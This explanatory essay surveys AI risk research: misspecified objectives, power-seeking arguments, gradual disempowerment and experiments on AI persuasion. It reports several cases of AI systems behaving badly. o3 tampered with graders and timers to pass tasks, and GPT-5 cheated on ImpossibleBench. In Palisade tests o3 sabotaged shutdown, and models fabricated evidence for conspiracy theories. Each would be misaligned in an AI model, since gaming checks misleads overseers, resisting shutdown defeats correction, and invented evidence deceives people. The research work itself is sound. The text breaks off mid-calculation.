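A decision is good only relative to an objective. An AI system that perfectly predicts the results of every action but has the wrong objective will reliably choose actions that nobody wants. Stuart Russell, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), considered this a more serious danger than machines becoming conscious. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes his two reasons: the machine's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources so that it can succeed at its task.

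Russell was replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* that the algorithm is the wrong thing to worry about. Lanier said that if someone invents a cheap assassination drone, society should control the drones, because it makes little difference whether terrorists or an AI system direct them. That is sensible advice about drones, but an AI system that makes decisions can affect the world without machinery of its own if people carry out its recommendations.

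A system that predicts accurately can still make bad decisions if it predicts the wrong thing. American hospitals have already had this problem with a much simpler system, which picked patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised their share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because costs did not reliably reflect how ill patients were.

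### Why neglected things go to extremes

Russell warned that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this and illustrated it with a service that recommends videos and articles. The service's total value is the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100.

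The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the service starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement, 6 for variety and 6 for well-being, a total of 18. No score can fall below zero. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because those are easier to measure. The total may rise at first, to as much as 20. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

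The proof is that the system has not finished optimizing while a neglected score is above its minimum, because it can still lower that score slightly and use what this frees up to raise a score that counts. The damage is certain only if the neglected things compete with the measured ones for the same resources and can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that people can end up better off if they revise the objective at regular intervals.

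An Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true when variables only have to reach ordinary values. A factory system that has to make about 100 widgets has no reason to turn everything into widgets. But if it is told to get as close to 100 as possible, it is again pursuing an extreme, and it could keep adding backup machines and inspections to remove any remaining doubt about the count.

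Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, made the stronger claim that the danger from systems pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes comes from their competence. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, with instructions to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits and then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would do little harm, because it could hardly get a change to the code accepted.

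Marklund and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe takes at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want. Here *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and *D* grows as acceptable outcomes get rarer. If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, the agent has to reach an acceptable one half the time, and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photo. The researchers expect real cases to need vastly more, since describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes.

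The result depends on how much can be learned about one outcome from another. The main theorem assumes that nothing can be learned this way, and an extension allows such learning only within groups of similar outcomes. Models trained on human writing can probably learn more than that, so the theorem is better evidence of how a catastrophe could happen than of how likely one is. Marklund and colleagues also proved that an agent with a flawed objective can still do better than no agent if its capabilities are suitably limited.

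### Overrating the best option

Choosing by imperfect estimates causes trouble even when the objective is right. Suppose ten investments are equally good and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. The one that looks best is probably the one with the luckiest error. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. With normally distributed errors, the winner looks better than it is by these amounts on average:

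| Number of options | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

An AI system that makes errors half as large as a person's but compares 1,000 options instead of ten will overrate its choice slightly more than the person does. This may partly explain why the AI-written research ideas that Si and colleagues tested, which came from thousands of candidates, lost their lead once people carried them out.

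When options differ in value, searching through more of them still finds a better one on average. The harm comes from believing the estimate, for example by going ahead with a project that looks profitable only because its value was overestimated. If true values vary as much as the errors do, only half of the winner's apparent lead is real, and a careful decision-maker can discount for that. Discounting is hardest for unfamiliar plans, because their errors are larger by an unknown amount.

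### Passing the test without doing the task

AI agents already meet the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had done this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but it found the answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. Asked ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. The rate was below 1% on a broader set of tasks, probably because o3 could not see the scoring code there.

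Ziqian Zhong and colleagues built a cleaner test, ImpossibleBench, later in 2025. They changed programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems in one version. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating, but a user would first have to know that cheating was likely. The suspect runs in METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that models still cheat.

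Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a program scores the work and a model can tamper with the scoring. It also shows how Russell's argument has changed since 2014, when he feared that machines would not know what people want. Models such as o3 can describe the user's intention correctly, but their training has rewarded something slightly different.

### Reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown

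Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Money, computing power and continued existence are useful whether a system's goal is to cure cancer or to make paperclips. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The paper adds that punishing a system for seeking power may only teach it to do so discreetly.

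Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among *n* other final states. If the values of all *n* + 1 states are independent random draws from the same distribution, shutdown is the best choice with probability 1/(*n* + 1). With nine other states, staying on is the best choice with probability 90%. The general theorem shows that in many environments, most possible objectives favour actions that keep more options open.

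The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in an environment it understands completely. It also counts every rearrangement of the values equally, whereas developers choose objectives and train models on human behaviour. Later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour, but still counted across possible goals and did not examine which ones training produces. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out five challenges to such theorems.

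*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems are strong enough to support the conclusion people draw from them. An agent may find extra resources useful without seeking so much that humanity loses control. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that they will, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, nobody can say whether a large bank balance or control of a laboratory gives it more power. Tarsney adds that the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. The argument is therefore weaker for today's agents than for those that would be hardest to stop.

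Experiments on shutdown are hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research told models that a computer would shut down partway through a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when models were clearly told that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models were probably trying to complete their task rather than to survive, but that is enough for Russell's argument to apply.

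*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance that an action will benefit people by 10 units and a 40% chance that it will harm them by 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If a person who knows which outcome would occur can stop the machine, letting that person decide has an expected value of 6, so the machine has a reason to leave its off switch working. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, or if the person often judges badly.

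### How authority moves without a takeover

People can lose control of decisions even when no AI system is trying to take it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. If an AI system picks three plans from a thousand and describes the trade-offs, it has much of the real authority, even though the manager who signs off on one of the three has formal authority.

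Competition encourages people to give up their remaining control over decisions. When a system is clearly more accurate, people who overrule it usually make its decisions worse, and checking its work takes time. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One follows its AI system's advice and grows by 15% a year, while the other insists on human judgement and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the first is 2.4 times as large as the second. AI systems could come to run an industry this way without anyone deciding that they should.

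This pressure has limits. A law that requires a human decision applies to every domestic competitor, so obeying it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, though it may not apply to foreign rivals. Owners can also delegate every daily decision while keeping the right to change the system's objective or replace the system, but that right is less useful if they can no longer tell when to use it.

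### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, buy, fight and vote. That need weakens as AI systems take over those roles. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and it could use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. As people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

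David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy spread because countries with educated citizens had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This account is disputable because people also won rights through protest and revolution, but many of those movements depended on strikes or on soldiers refusing to shoot. Strikes and refusals would have less effect if AI could do the work and operate the weapons.

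*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing accounts of humans gradually losing power to AI either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Those owners would want truthful AI advisers, who would warn them that they were losing control, and there would be few enough owners to co-ordinate. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It also argues that a gradual process would probably leave time to respond.

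The critique is persuasive about the owners, though legal ownership does not guarantee control. The British tax authority, for example, still collects money in the King's name, and the King has almost no say in how much. But kings knew they were losing that power, because they lost it through civil war and revolution. The critique offers little comfort to everyone else, because citizens without influence may not care much whether a machine or a billionaire has it.

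Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. People organise, strike, pass laws and change their minds about a technology. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. The open letter from AI company employees in July 2026 is a small example. Such resistance makes it less likely that people will become irrelevant without a struggle, but it might not succeed.

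*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts dependence on AI, or even a temporary loss of control, as an existential catastrophe only if people also permanently lose every realistic way to regain control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that might happen. Human deliberation looks slow, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, and eventually they can no longer challenge the AI's decisions, even though they still vote.

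### What happens to people's skills

Parts of that chain can be tested now. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But this was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed too.

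Randomised studies of learning have found a similar effect. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that pupils who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, but scored 17% lower in an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported that programmers who learned a new software library with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI.

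Losing a skill to a machine is often acceptable, as with mental arithmetic, but it is dangerous when people need the skill to notice the machine's mistakes. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models this as a loop in which people delegate more as their skill falls further behind the AI's, and lose more skill as they delegate. The model has two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them. In the model, delegation can improve results in the short term but worsen them in the long term. One remedy the paper considers is to change reliance on AI cautiously.

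Besides losing skill, organisations that buy forecasts instead of making their own may lose a check on political polarisation. Harford cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

People do not automatically defer to AI systems, however. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI forecasters put the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Its author, whose movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. That may be right, but people provide little oversight if they defer on routine matters and resist whenever they dislike the answer.

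### When everyone uses the same model

If many institutions rely on one model, they share its mistakes. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects a qualified applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will reject one qualified applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, all five will reject one in ten.

The average number of errors can stay the same while the danger grows. If a hundred banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, about one will fail each year. If they can only fail together, typically none will fail for decades and then the whole system will collapse. A regulator who looked at each bank separately would see the same 1% risk in both cases.

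Buying AI systems from different companies only partly protects against them making the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that employers can end up with worse hires overall if they all switch to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

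When institutions share a model, one correction can fix an error everywhere, whereas the errors of a thousand human loan officers have to be corrected one by one. Whether this advantage outweighs the harm from repeating the same error everywhere depends on how quickly someone notices it. Shared errors are harder to notice because no institution has a different answer to compare.

### Who owns the best forecaster

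A small advantage in prediction can quickly produce large gains if its owner can use it often. Suppose an AI forecaster correctly estimates a 55% chance of an event that the market puts at 50%, and its owner bets a tenth of their money on it at even odds. Repeating such bets typically increases the money by about 0.5% per bet, or about twelvefold after 500 bets.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one company founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Founders with good results are more likely to talk about them, so these claims are weak evidence of typical returns. The first founder said he couldn't do it again, because his system had already taken the easy money and others with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

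Competition limits the best forecaster's advantage in public markets, where prices soon reflect what that forecaster knows. It limits the advantage less in private matters, such as which companies to buy or how a rival government will react in negotiations. The forecaster's owner could also sell slightly biased forecasts to everyone else. The essay suggests using prediction markets to expose such bias, which would work for questions that resolve soon. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's observation that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Powerful companies that predict people's behavior may also be able to make those predictions come true.

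### Simulated military decisions

Military leaders have strong reasons to want better forecasts, and researchers have begun testing what models would advise. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when told the game had a deadline.

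In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, tested seven slightly older models on hundreds of foreign policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation far more often than others, and the models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. A government that changed its AI supplier could therefore change the foreign policy advice it receives without realising it.

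These simulations are poor predictions of a real war. No people played Payne's games for comparison, no lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the crisis as a story in which something dramatic ought to happen. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and simulated teams of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices, although the models' choices varied with the instructions and could be more aggressive.

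No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A more realistic danger is that a model drafts the options for a leader who has twenty minutes to choose. None of these studies measured how much such a list would change an experienced leader's decision.

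## Persuasion: how AI compares with expert humans

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and then rate it again. The change in their ratings doesn't measure persuasion well by itself, because ratings also change for other reasons. For example, people who give an extreme rating the first time often give a milder one the second time. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to an active control, such as a conversation with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, adjusted for their ratings beforehand. If both groups start at 45, and one ends at 58 after a persuasive conversation while the other ends at 46 after a neutral one, the effect is 12 points.

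The same conversation can produce very different numbers depending on how a study measures persuasion. Some studies count how many people are on each side, while others report standard deviations, which compare the shift with the usual spread of opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That shift would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the conversation moved 21% of people to the chatbot's side.

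### From written messages to conversations

Early AI systems persuaded people about as well as humans did. Huang and Wang's 2023 review of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that the two had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on people's intentions.

Language models then began to write persuasive text themselves. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that messages from a model shifted opinions even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor turning it into a dialogue was clearly better than sending everyone the same text. Two much larger studies, published in December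 2025, gave different results.

In the first study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before three national elections. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous elections. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, perhaps because people there had less fixed opinions of the candidates.

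Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate the chatbots argued for. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* similarly found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their views on policy issues but could not make them more confident. In the American experiment, the chatbots rarely changed how people planned to vote. Argyle told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the other candidate without changing how they felt about their own.

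The second study tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Here conversation clearly helped. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Other changes had these effects:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
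|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The third method has the chatbot draft at least 12 replies each turn. A second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, chooses the one it predicts will change the participant's mind the most. This made a small Llama model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI doesn't require the largest models. The small benefit from personal information is more surprising, because many people had feared that AI would persuade mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person.

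Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the chatbots' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that a model that has to produce a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. False claims did not seem to be persuasive in themselves, since a large Llama model told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive.

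In Lin's experiments, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that this happened even though the chatbots were instructed to stick to the facts.

By the end of 2025, models also outperformed real campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how far people could be persuaded to support a proposal to let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents. A campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with AI raised it by 20.3 on average. But the video lasted a minute at most, while people typically exchanged seven rounds of messages with the AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI argues better than a person given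 the same task.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, released in June 2026 and revised in November) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. A website then randomly matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chatbot, without telling them whether they were talking to a person. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with the fact-based instructions that had worked best in 2025.

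The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. They helped the debaters by letting them vote on which positions to argue and paying them for about eight hours of research. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did compared with the AI, and the best of them won £1,000. Another group was the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

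| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads in the first four rows are calculated using the AI's average over three experiments. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. By that measure, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching.

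AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten positions. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. The best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 points for the AI in the same two experiments.

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims, but the debaters' persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

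Limiting the AI to about the debaters' length and speed made much more difference. A debater normally wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its advantage therefore came from how much it could write, not from making better use of a short message than a well-prepared champion. That is still an advantage, because nobody who wanted to persuade people would slow the AI down.

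This also suggests that the AI's lead might shrink in spoken conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, less than a quarter of normal speaking speed, and an AI could speak no faster than its listener could follow. Voice and physical presence might help humans too. The experiments tested only text, and their rules stopped people from pasting in prepared arguments or typing while they waited for a reply.

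The persuaders and participants were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor might persuade someone more easily than either a debater or an AI. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. The results are strong evidence that AI beats excellent arguers in written debate with strangers, and a growing share of political campaigning takes this form.

### Whether AI wins by making more claims

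Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly because it made more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a linear fit on the logarithm of the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). On this fit, going from 5 claims to 10 should add as much persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

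Participants' ratings support this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell only about half as much.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants thought the persuader had made things up.

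The explanation still has gaps. The R² of 0.89 is based on the averages of 13 groups, so it gives little evidence about why any one person changed their mind. Restricting the AI also reduced its word count and speed along with its number of claims, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the three. Even if the number of claims is what matters, it could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

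The coached debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that they went from roughly three to between four and five. Yet they were about as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about 12. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average than the AI's, or the debaters also persuaded people in some other way.

Chen, Kalla and Le found a further exception when they used the 2025 study's instruction to rely on facts. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference to the other three models in the experiment. Claim density is the best explanation so far of AI's lead over human experts, but telling a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive.

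### Donations and petitions

People can change a rating without giving up any money, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £824,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded slightly more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

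The gap is large, but the conditions favored Claude. The canvassers had to type, and Claude had instructions based on earlier research into what makes people donate. Participants also had very little at stake, because they were giving away money they had only just received. The experiment therefore doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

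In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

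The second experiment compared eight strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue raised signatures the least, by 16.2 percentage points, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. Helping people plan exactly how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

Across strategies and models, the effect on opinions had no significant correlation with the effect on signatures. This evidence is limited, because the researchers had only 15 combinations to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, and the eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. But a plausible reason for the difference is that opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Supporters needed a reason to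 act, and more evidence for what they believed would not necessarily provide one.

The claim-density explanation therefore probably doesn't extend to political action. It may not explain the donations either, although Claude did tell people what their money would achieve. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and help with planning, so the ratings can't show which methods worked.

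### Belief in conspiracy theories

If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, AI should be able to promote false beliefs about as well as it corrects them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

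These figures only measure change from before to after, since the study had no neutral conversation for comparison. Earlier experiments of the same kind found almost no change after neutral conversations, so the missing comparison probably matters little. Truth did have some advantage. Changes of 40 points or more were over twice as common when the model argued against the theory than when it argued for it.

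One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Corrections worked for most people, and in the first experiment they left average belief 5.8 points lower than at the start. But participants received the corrections immediately, and people outside an experiment might never receive them.

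Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective. In some conversations the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, because the accurate evidence contradicted it. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points when they were allowed to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, but most developers in this test had not done so.

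The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory lowered the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised it by at most 9 points. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which may slow the spread of false claims between people.

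### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of persuasion fades, whether a human or an AI does the persuading. In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment lasted that long.

In September 2026, in the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments of the contest with human experts rate their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

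An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from people just telling researchers what they want to hear. But the effect shrank by about six sevenths, which seriously limits what one conversation can do. Someone who wanted a lasting change would probably have to repeat the message, which none of these experiments tested.

### Why AI persuades less in everyday use

Velez and colleagues tested repeated messages in a setting closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips and looking up facts. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. It did so for the next eight weeks, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and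 then for just a sentence or two. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation. On the yes-or-no question, the covert persuasion moved about 1% of people to the chatbot's side, compared with 21% for the open conversation. The 1% could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6% to 3.7%.

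This result is more consistent with the earlier ones than it seems. The open conversation had an effect of about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the 12.9 points that AI achieved in the British contest. The experiments therefore found similar effects when people discussed an issue with a persuasive AI, but differed in how often people did so.

To be persuaded, people have to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies need to account for both steps. Most do not, because they pay people to have the conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) similarly notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure".

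The numbers from Velez and colleagues show how much each step matters. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met at least one persuasive mention by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

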